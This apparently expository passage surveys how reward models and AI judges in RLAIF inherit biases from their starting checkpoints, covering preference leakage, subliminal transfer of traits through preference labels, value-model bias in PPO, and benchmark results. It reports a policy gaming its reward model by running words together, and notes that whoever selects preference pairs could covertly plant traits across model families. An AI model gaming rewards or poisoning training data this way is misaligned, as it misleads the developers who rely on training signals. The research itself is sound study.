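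Further runs varied the source and amount of data, and an exploratory one added a third family, Qwen:

| Starting models compared | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained, but shrank with more data |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
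| Llama and Gemma, regularised reward models | 632,000, then the Skywork pairs | Remained large |

The source of the data made little difference. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the others seemed to widen during training on the Skywork pairs.

The regularised models in the last row come from Yang and colleagues' 2024 work on preserving hidden states. The models keep the original language-model head, and their regulariser could preserve the checkpoint's values along with its hidden states. Christian and colleagues used the existing models and didn't train unregularised versions on the same data, so they can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the regulariser.

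The figure of 100,000 pairs depends heavily on the setup. The two main models are small, and the researchers trained them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the copied weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights might erase the inherited preferences with fewer pairs. But the gap between the language models grew with size, so larger reward models might need more pairs. The content of the pairs probably matters too, since 100,000 coding comparisons would contain little about love or freedom.

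One-word answers are also unlike what a policy normally writes. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but it built these by searching for high-scoring sequences, and they aren't normal prose either. Christian and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning with their reward models, so it is unknown whether a policy trained with the Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice than one trained with the Gemma-based reward model.

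### A preference for text from the same family

Full-length answers show a different kind of inheritance. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen checkpoints. Some of the eight models write better answers than others, so a Llama-based reward model might score Llama's answers highly just because they are good. The researchers therefore compared the ranks that different reward models gave the same answers. If Llama's answers average second place with Llama-based reward models and third place with Qwen-based ones, the difference must come from the reward models, because the answers are identical.

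Reward models ranked text from their own starting model, or from its family, higher than other reward models did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight, but it was statistically significant and appeared with both the Tulu and the Skywork preference data. Reward models trained on the Tulu data, which include answers by the Tulu SFT model, also ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on the Skywork data did.

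The Tulu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, yet Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based ones did. Part of this preference must therefore come from training after pretraining, which differed between the two.

### Judges and the students of related models

AI judges show a similar preference, which extends to models trained on answers from related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

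The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate across two judges. If each of two students wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other's teacher is, both average 50% and the score is 20%. The measured scores were 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Both pairs with a strong effect included Gemini, so it may account for much of the bias. Students built on Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern.

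Using GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
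| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

When asked, the judges could barely recognise their own students' answers. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

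RLAIF instead uses the related model as a source of labels. Li and colleagues also tested this case. They fine-tuned the student on human-written data, had it write pairs of answers, and trained it with DPO on the large models' verdicts. The leakage score was only 5.2%. Even that score is hard to interpret as bias, because training on a judge's verdicts is supposed to produce answers the judge likes. Whether or not the score reflects bias, the judge that supplied the labels is a poor choice for the final evaluation, because the policy has been trained on its preferences.

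The bias can also affect the labels if the paired answers come from different models. A judge may then favour the style of answers from models trained on its outputs or related to it. When the SFT model writes both answers, the judge has less opportunity to favour one for its origin.

### Traits that pass through preference labels

A model can also acquire a trait from data that appear unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a language model that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. The effect was clear when both models started from the same checkpoint, but did not appear when they were initialised independently.

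Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone could carry such a trait. An unbiased student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence became under this instruction than under a neutral one. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

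As a check, the researchers trained another student with every label reversed. On 96% of questions asking for its favourite animal, the normally trained student gave the lion a higher probability than the reversed student did. The figure was 82% for the cat and 52%, about chance, for the panda. The labels therefore passed on a preference for two of the three animals, though the number sequences never mentioned an animal.

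This procedure selects for the bias much more directly than ordinary labelling does, because subtracting the neutral judge's score removes nearly everything else. Magistrali and colleagues also tried something closer to RLAIF, in which the judge read two sequences and chose one, with the probabilities averaged over both orders. When only the judge's instruction contained the bias, the three percentages fell to 12% for the lion, 0% for the cat and 34% for the panda, all below chance. When the judge was also fine-tuned to have the bias, they were 84%, 2% and 62%. The labels clearly changed the students, but did not reliably move them toward the judge's bias.

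Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge model's preference can pass to a student model during reinforcement learning. The students, which had one to two billion weights, wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the reward was the log-likelihood that the judge gave the text. When the judge was the student's own starting model with an added preference for one animal, the preference passed to the student in 18 of 46 valid experiments. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and few were detectable in the animals that students named.

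Kim and Choi then changed only the judge. None of the 46 experiments with a judge from the other family showed reliable transfer, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger judges. These judges' scores still contained a trace of the preferred animal, but the trace raised the scores of different strings, which didn't move the student in the same direction. Some of the larger judges came from the student's own family, so having the same developer or family name was not enough for reliable transfer.

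A bias can also pass between models that started from different checkpoints, though the effect is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*) trained Pythia models with 160 million weights on number sequences from teachers biased toward an animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than every untreated control did, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

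Ordinary text can carry traits between model families more easily than numbers can. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* traces such effects to an approximately linear structure in language models' log-probabilities. A selection method based on this structure keeps the preference pairs that best match a hidden instruction, even though the pairs appear unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on pairs selected with a small OLMo model strengthens the chosen trait in that model and in others, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Someone who controls which pairs enter a dataset could therefore influence models from several families, even if no single pair looks suspicious.

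All these experiments trained the student directly rather than training a separate reward model on the judge's labels and then using it for reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether a hidden trait would survive that extra step.

### Errors shared through pretraining

Reward models built on the same checkpoint also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, and repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes, up to three billion weights.

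On held-out preference pairs, the 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate. They disagreed about answers that one of them had selected as the best of several. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model overrated those answers, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower. This gap persisted in larger models. For summaries and helpful dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

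Averaging several reward models removes only errors that they don't share. Suppose each model's error has three independent parts: one from the labels (*u*), one from pretraining (*v*) and one from the particular reward-model run (*w*). For an average of *n* models trained on the same labels, the variance of the error is

$$\text{same pretraining run: }\ \mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(v)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{n}$$

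$$\text{different pretraining runs: }\ \mathrm{Var}(u)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(w)}{n}$$

If each part has a variance of 1, a single model's error has a variance of 3. Averaging five models lowers it to 2.2 if they share a pretraining run and to 1.4 if they don't. The part from the labels stays at 1 however many models are averaged.

In experiments with T5 reward models, ensembles from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from one run, but in both kinds, all members shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for summary quality wrote overly long summaries. Checkpoints from one developer usually share much more than these T5 models did, including instruction data and sometimes weights, so their errors may overlap even more.

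### When the judge, reward model and policy are relatives

No published experiment cited here varies all three relationships together, so the combined effect has to be inferred from separate results.

If the judge and the reward model come from the same family, the labels may not correct the preferences the reward model inherited. For example, a judge that favours agency would tend to produce labels that favour it too, and a reward model from the same family would already share that preference. Labels from another family might counteract it. Christian and colleagues showed that shared labels can bring two reward models closer together, but they didn't vary the judge's family, so its effect remains a hypothesis.

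If the reward model and the policy are related, a general preference for the family's text may do little. During reinforcement learning the policy writes every answer, so an equal bonus for all of them changes nothing. A problem arises if the bonus is larger for answers that the starting model finds more probable. Suppose that the policy, the reference model and the reward model all start from the same checkpoint, and that the reward is a learned part *g* plus *c* times the checkpoint's log-probability. The best policy is then

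$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+c/\tau}\,e^{g(x,y)/\tau}$$

The exponent makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. With *c* = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 5.2 times as likely, even though the labels rate them equally. Kim and Choi observed this narrowing when the judge's log-likelihood was the whole reward. *c* is unknown for reward models trained on preference pairs, and Christian and colleagues' results suggest only that it may be above zero for some kinds of answer.

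Hidden traits can pass between a judge and a policy that are the same model, but the clear demonstrations of this used log-likelihoods. Results were inconsistent when the judge chose between two answers, as it normally does in RLAIF. For direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues started the policy from the same checkpoint as the judge. This is closer to Kim and Choi's setup, although Lee and colleagues' judge rated the quality of the answers.

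Starting from an unrelated model isn't clearly better, because the reward model then inherits that model family's leanings instead. Even within the Llama family, Malik and colleagues got worse policies from reward models built on Llama Instruct than from those built on the policy's own Tulu line with the same data. An unrelated model is most practical for the final evaluation, where it can't distort training.

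### An audit with two families

A developer can estimate how much the starting checkpoint affects the rewards by training two small reward models from different families on the same labels and comparing their rewards. Models with two or three billion weights are large enough for a first test, since Christian and colleagues found clear differences at that size.

1. Train from each checkpoint with two random seeds, keeping the pairs and the settings the same. The four runs show how much reward models differ by chance.
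2. Have the policy write two answers to each of about 2,000 prompts, including questions of advice and opinion that the preference data cover thinly. Score all the answers with all four models.
3. Count how often two models prefer different answers. Raw scores from different models aren't comparable.
4. Subtract the disagreement between seeds from the disagreement between families. If two seeds disagree on 8% of pairs and two families on 15%, the choice of family accounts for roughly seven points.
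5. Read the pairs on which both seeds of one family firmly oppose both seeds of the other. Look for a common topic or style, and ask people which answer is better.
6. Run the one-word search on a few questions about values, in both the "best" and "worst" forms. The inputs are short, so even a full vocabulary takes little computation.

If the disagreements concentrate on one topic, the developer can collect more labels there, preferably from people or from a judge outside both families. A low disagreement rate does not rule out biases that both reward models share. Both learned from the same labels, so a judge's preference for long answers would appear in both and cause no disagreement. The two families may also have been trained on much of the same web text. The gap between Llama and Gemma grew with model size, so a small pair could understate the difference between full-sized reward models.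 The scoring step is therefore worth repeating with the production model once it exists.

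## Running reinforcement learning against the reward model, and the results

Once the reward model is trained, its weights stay fixed while the policy trains against it. Lee and colleagues trained the policy in batches of 128 and went through their prompts eight times.

### One training step

A step starts when the policy samples an answer to a prompt. The reward model reads the finished answer and returns a score, *r*. The program also computes how much more probable the answer is under the current policy than under the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm of that ratio is the KL divergence, so charging each answer for its own log-ratio amounts to a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues weight the score and the charge with a single number, β:

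$$R(x,y)=(1-\beta)\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

They set β to 0.05. An answer with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 10 has a net reward of 0.95 × 2.0 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.40. An answer with a reward of 2.3 and a log-ratio of 25 has a net reward of 0.94. The reward model scores the second answer higher, but training favours the first because the policy had to move much further from the SFT model to write the second.

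A log-ratio of 10 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write the answer. For a 40-token summary, that requires an average increase of only 28% in each token's probability, because these increases multiply across tokens.

Huang and colleagues subtract the KL penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the token that ends the text. An answer without an end token gets a fixed score of −1. The policy can still drift despite the penalty. In two of their runs with a one-billion-weight policy, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which with their penalty coefficient of 0.05 reduced the reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. The reward model's scores rose enough to outweigh this, so both runs ended with a higher net reward than the others. But the policy had learned to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to human-written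 ones less than 20% of the time.

The net reward alone doesn't show whether an answer should become more or less common, because the reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. A net reward of 1.40 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt. If the baseline is 1.20, the first answer has an advantage of 0.20 and the second an advantage of −0.26. The policy's weights θ then change in proportion to

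$$\big(R(x,y)-\text{baseline}\big)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

which makes the first answer more probable and the second less so. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged but makes the individual updates less noisy.

### Three ways to use the score

Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, the simplest of the common algorithms, with a learned baseline. The baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. Each token's advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction.

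Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also has a value model, but it reuses each batch for several updates. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. To limit these updates, PPO removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, which was 20% in their case. PPO also compares the value model's predictions at successive tokens to help estimate which parts of an answer earned the reward.

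Group-based methods drop the value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their scores supply the baseline. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes how the methods differ. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other answers in the group. ReMax subtracts the score of the answer the policy generates by always picking the most probable token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread of its scores. Dropping the value model saves memory, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, but every prompt needs several answers.

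GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores within a group, so four answers that score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same advantages as four that score 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005. Training on soft labels leads a reward model to give answers of similar quality similar scores, but GRPO scales those small gaps up to the same size as large ones. A developer who clamped the labels to keep rewards moderate would therefore lose part of the benefit.

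*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct as the policy. PPO's penalty held the KL divergence at about 0.43. GRPO earned competitive rewards, but its divergence kept growing and reached roughly twice that level.

### What the value model starts from

REINFORCE with a learned baseline and PPO both use a value model, so a developer who uses either must also choose which checkpoint to start that model from. Lee and colleagues started it from the SFT model. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's summarisation pipeline and started it from the reward model, which already turns text into scores on the right scale. They cite earlier work in which this improved the first policy updates and reduced drift.

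The reward model, however, has learned to score only finished answers. For the summary described earlier, which Huang and colleagues' policy wrote, its output was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at the third from last and 0.65 at the end. If these outputs were used as predictions of the final reward, the first token would look 5.5 points better than expected and the third from last only 2.5 points better, regardless of the summary's quality. PPO programs usually centre the advantages on zero, so training would make early tokens more likely and late ones less likely.

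Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a serious failure to this bias. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. Under ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy ended at 5.6%. Training the value model before reinforcement learning began, on the rewards earned by answers from the frozen policy, raised accuracy to 29.4%. They then also trained the value model on the full final reward at every token, while giving less weight to distant tokens in the policy's updates. Accuracy reached 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

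The rewards in that experiment came from a program that checked the answers, but the bias arises in the value model, so it could also affect long answers scored by a reward model. The bias did less visible harm to Huang and colleagues' summaries, which had at most 53 tokens. More value pretraining isn't always better. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy was 20.6% after 50 steps, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150.

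Recent work still pretrains the value model but changes the data. *Le Critique* (2026) started its value model as a copy of the policy with a random scoring head and pretrained it for only 20 steps. The paper suggests using answers from several policies so that the value model handles changes in the policy better. *S3AC* (2026) tested this and found that such a value model predicted rewards more accurately early in training than one pretrained only on the starting policy's answers, but the gap narrowed as training went on. The random head had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates.

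A better value model can't correct errors in the reward model. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) argues that value estimates derived from a fixed reward model contain no information beyond the original preference data. If the AI judge favoured long answers, the value model will also predict higher rewards for them.

### The optimal policy

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows how much the result depends on the policy's start. For a single prompt, define

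$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, this is the formula behind POLAR. Substituting it into the objective cancels the terms with π_ref and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\log Z(x)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

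The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Lee and colleagues' version has the same solution with τ = β/(1 − β), or about 0.053. A reward gap of 0.3 therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e^5.7, or about 300. The log-ratios of the two answers in the worked example should differ by 5.7 but differ by 15, so the policy has moved too far towards the second answer. At the optimum, every answer to a prompt has the same net reward.

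The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior (the probabilities before any evidence) and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Suppose the SFT model explains its refusal in one answer out of a thousand and refuses curtly in the rest. If explained refusals get a reward 0.3 higher than curt ones, the optimal policy gives explanations 23% of the time, rising to 93% if the difference is 0.5. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

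The policy's starting weights also limit what reinforcement learning can teach in practice, because the reward model can score only answers that the policy writes. Huang and colleagues sampled a million answers in each run. A behaviour that the SFT model shows once in ten million answers would probably never appear in such a run, unless rewards for similar answers first made it more common.

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) uses the same formula to study how a model can improve by training on its own judgements. In logarithms, the formula adds the reward to the starting model's preferences. Young represents each answer as a vector and assumes that its log-probability, the judge's preference and its true safety all depend linearly on that vector. Let *w* be the direction the starting model favours, *v_c* the direction the judge favours under its instruction, and *v** the direction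 of true safety. Training then moves the model's direction from *w* to *w* + *v_c*/τ.

In Young's example, the safety direction *v** is (1, 0). The starting model's direction, (0.1, 0.995), is nearly perpendicular to it, while the judge's, (0.95, 0.31), is close to it. With τ = 1, adding the two gives (1.05, 1.305), which raises the cosine similarity with *v** from 0.1 to 0.63. By the same arithmetic, an instruction that activates a direction opposed to safety makes the model less safe.

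Young proves that, for small changes, the gain also depends on how much the starting policy's answers vary in safety. If they hardly vary, training has little to select from. The theory also limits the gain, because no instruction can make a judge recognise a harm that its representations don't encode. But Young assumes that the instruction points the judge almost exactly at true safety, and whether it does is the main uncertainty in practice.

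### Results of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues trained a new starting policy before reinforcement learning. They took an assistant trained only for helpfulness and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The assistant criticised its own answer under one of the written principles, rewrote it, and repeated this until each prompt had four revisions. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. This model already wrote milder answers, which reduced the need for exploration during reinforcement learning. For that stage, they added almost a million model-written prompts, about half of them meant to provoke harm.

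Crowdworkers then held conversations in which two models each proposed a reply, and picked the better reply. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

The largest models had 52 billion parameters. At a given level of helpfulness, models trained with AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also hardly ever gave evasive answers. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, the policy became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

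The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the policies trained on human labels also started from a plain pretrained model and had no revision stage. In addition, the crowdworkers who rated the policies were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels often rewarded evasion. They rated the policy trained on human labels for both qualities as less harmless late in training, but its answers became steadily less harmful according to a separate model that scored harm on a fixed scale from 0 to 4. The policy's evasiveness therefore probably explains some of its low rating from the crowdworkers.

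### Results of the PaLM 2 experiments

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more closely, using the same pairs and the same starting policy for both. Three people ranked the answers to each test prompt, without ties. The table shows the percentage of the time they preferred the first policy named, before and after correcting for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | After correction | Helpful dialogue | After correction |
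|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| RLHF against SFT | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |
| RLAIF with same-size judge against SFT | 68 | 59 | Not tested | Not tested |

The length correction uses a regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, and takes its prediction for answers of equal length. This removes more than half of the apparent gain on summaries. Neither AI nor human labels have a clear advantage before or after the correction. This is surprising for helpful dialogue, because the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human preferences 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels.

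For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately. They considered 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. Correcting for length slightly widened the gap. Of the three tasks, only this one showed AI labels doing significantly better than human labels. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier crowdwork, so part of the lead may come from weaknesses in that dataset.

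On the Stanford Human Preferences data, which come from Reddit, neither AI nor human labels meaningfully improved on the SFT model after the length correction.

#### A judge no larger than the policy

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, repeats the criticism that many of RLAIF's gains may come from using a judge much stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues' test with the extra-small PaLM 2 as judge is evidence against this. Its labels matched human preferences much less often than the large judge's did, yet raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant, and both figures were 59% after the length correction. However, the small judge had general instruction tuning, while the policy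 had been trained only to summarise, so the judge's training may have covered aspects of good writing that the policy's had not.

Better labels did help in another test, where policies trained on labels produced with the detailed instruction and written reasoning beat those trained on labels from the short instruction 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction. The detailed setup beat the SFT model 67% of the time in this evaluation and 71% in the main one, so differences of a few points between separate evaluations mean little.

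#### Human and AI labels together

Lee and colleagues also trained a summary reward model on human and AI labels together. Raters preferred the policy trained with it to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. After the length correction, the figures were 61% and 67%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they ranked them about equally. The AI labels probably added little because the human dataset was already large and covered the same task. Lee and colleagues suggest two untested alternatives: collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training with AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers.

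Combining human and AI feedback may be more useful when the AI judge has a known weakness. The 2025 review cites 2024 work in which AI feedback made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct, and the model's developers added human feedback to preserve helpfulness.

### Larger comparisons and replications

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared preference datasets on a wider range of tasks. They started both the policy and the reward model from Tulu 2 13B, an earlier model in the Tulu series, and averaged the results over six groups of skills:

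| Preference data for the reward model | Source of the labels | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | AI | 62.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes by website users | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers | 55.9 |
| None (Tulu 2 before PPO) | None | 56.8 |

The two datasets with AI labels scored highest, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. Two AlpacaFarm datasets, one labelled by people and one by GPT-4, allow a closer comparison. Models trained with DPO averaged 56.2 using the human-labelled set and 56.9 using the GPT-4 set, which was twice as large. This is more consistent with Lee and colleagues' tie than with a general advantage for AI labels. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion weights raised the UltraFeedback average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on school mathematics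 rose from 53% to 58%.

With the same data, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, even though both aim at the same optimal policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) finds most support for the explanation that a reward model that recognises good answers can be much simpler than a policy that writes them, so it needs less data to learn. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

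*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI recipe on Llama 3 8B, with DPO replacing both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The success rate of attempts to provoke harmful answers fell by 40.8%, and helpfulness fell by 9.8%. Some answers ended by repeating a polite sentence over and over. The paper traces this to repeated emojis in the revisions used for supervised fine-tuning, so a fault in the starting policy survived preference training. The approach has also been used in larger projects. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values.

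Other recent work improves how the reward model or the policy is trained. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2026) builds preference pairs of varying difficulty and trains the reward model on them in a planned order. It reports reward models that generalise better and clearly better policies, with no extra computation when the reward model is in use. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the usual limit on how far each update can move the policy. With a Llama-based reward model, its method reached higher rewards than GRPO for both a Gemma and a Qwen policy. The Qwen policy won 80.9% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge. None of these later studies uses current models to repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels on the same pairs.

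Scores from AI judges also need checking against human judgments. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model without telling the evaluators which was which. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy for 50.7% of prompts and the starting model for 8.7%. For a majority of four AI judges, the figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. Most of the difference arises because people called more ties. When ties are excluded, the trained policy won 85% of the time with people and 83% with the AI judges. The test was small and the annotators weren't experts.

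## Testing whether a reward model suits the policy it will train

Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of a finished reward model, is easy to compute but only weakly predicts how good the policy will be. In Lee and colleagues' summary experiments, a reward model with 77.9% accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 74.2%. Dou and colleagues' 1.8B and 7B POLAR reward models predicted human preferences about equally well, but a Llama policy averaged 52.7 on 20 benchmarks after training with the smaller model and 56.3 after training with the larger one.

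Held-out pairs normally contain answers from models other than the policy, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the policy's answers. Accuracy on these pairs also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, which affects training under most reinforcement learning algorithms.

### The RewardBench 2 training runs

Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models, which is the most direct test so far of whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the result of training with it. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. They ran PPO on prompts from the Tulu preference data with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs.

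They also used every reward model for best-of-N selection. The same Tulu SFT model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, and they took the answer with the highest reward as its response. The last two columns below average different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
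| Tulu start, Tulu data or both datasets | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Tulu start, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Llama Instruct start, Tulu data or both datasets | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Tulu start, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score did not predict the policy's score. The reward models' scores span 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained with them span barely more than one. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. All nine policies scored close to Tulu 3 8B DPO (60.3), which was trained on the Tulu preference data without a reward model, so the data may have limited their scores.

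The benchmark did identify broken reward models. Among the three trained on flipped labels, a lower benchmark score went with a worse policy. The policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, in order from the highest-scoring reward model to the lowest.

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking one answer from 16, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The best of these policies did no better than one trained against flipped labels. Some runs differ only in the reward model's starting checkpoint. With the Tulu data, one epoch and the same learning rate, policies trained with two reward models that started from Tulu SFT scored 59.5 and 60.3, and one trained with a reward model from Llama Instruct scored 56.4. With both datasets, the policies scored 60.4 for Tulu SFT and 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama Instruct. Reward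 models with identical settings led to policies that differed by about a point, so gaps of three to six points are probably real. Lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 didn't remove them.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage. Sharing a base model wasn't enough, since Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct have the same one. The reward model didn't have to start from the policy's exact checkpoint either, since two of the nine successful reward models started from the later Tulu RL checkpoint. The evidence is thin because it rests on three reward models from one other checkpoint and on a single policy. None of the 17 reward models came from a different pretrained family.

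The two reward models trained only on Skywork data started from the policy's own checkpoint and still lowered its score by two to three points. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts, since PPO used Tulu prompts that were absent from these reward models' training data. The missing answers could equally explain it, because leaving out the Tulu data removed answers written by the policy as well as the prompts.

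Other benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based reward models scored 88.6 to 89.3, while the nine successful ones scored 76.2 to 85.9. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe rather than use its checkpoint. This means training on the same preference data but starting from a model in the policy's own lineage.

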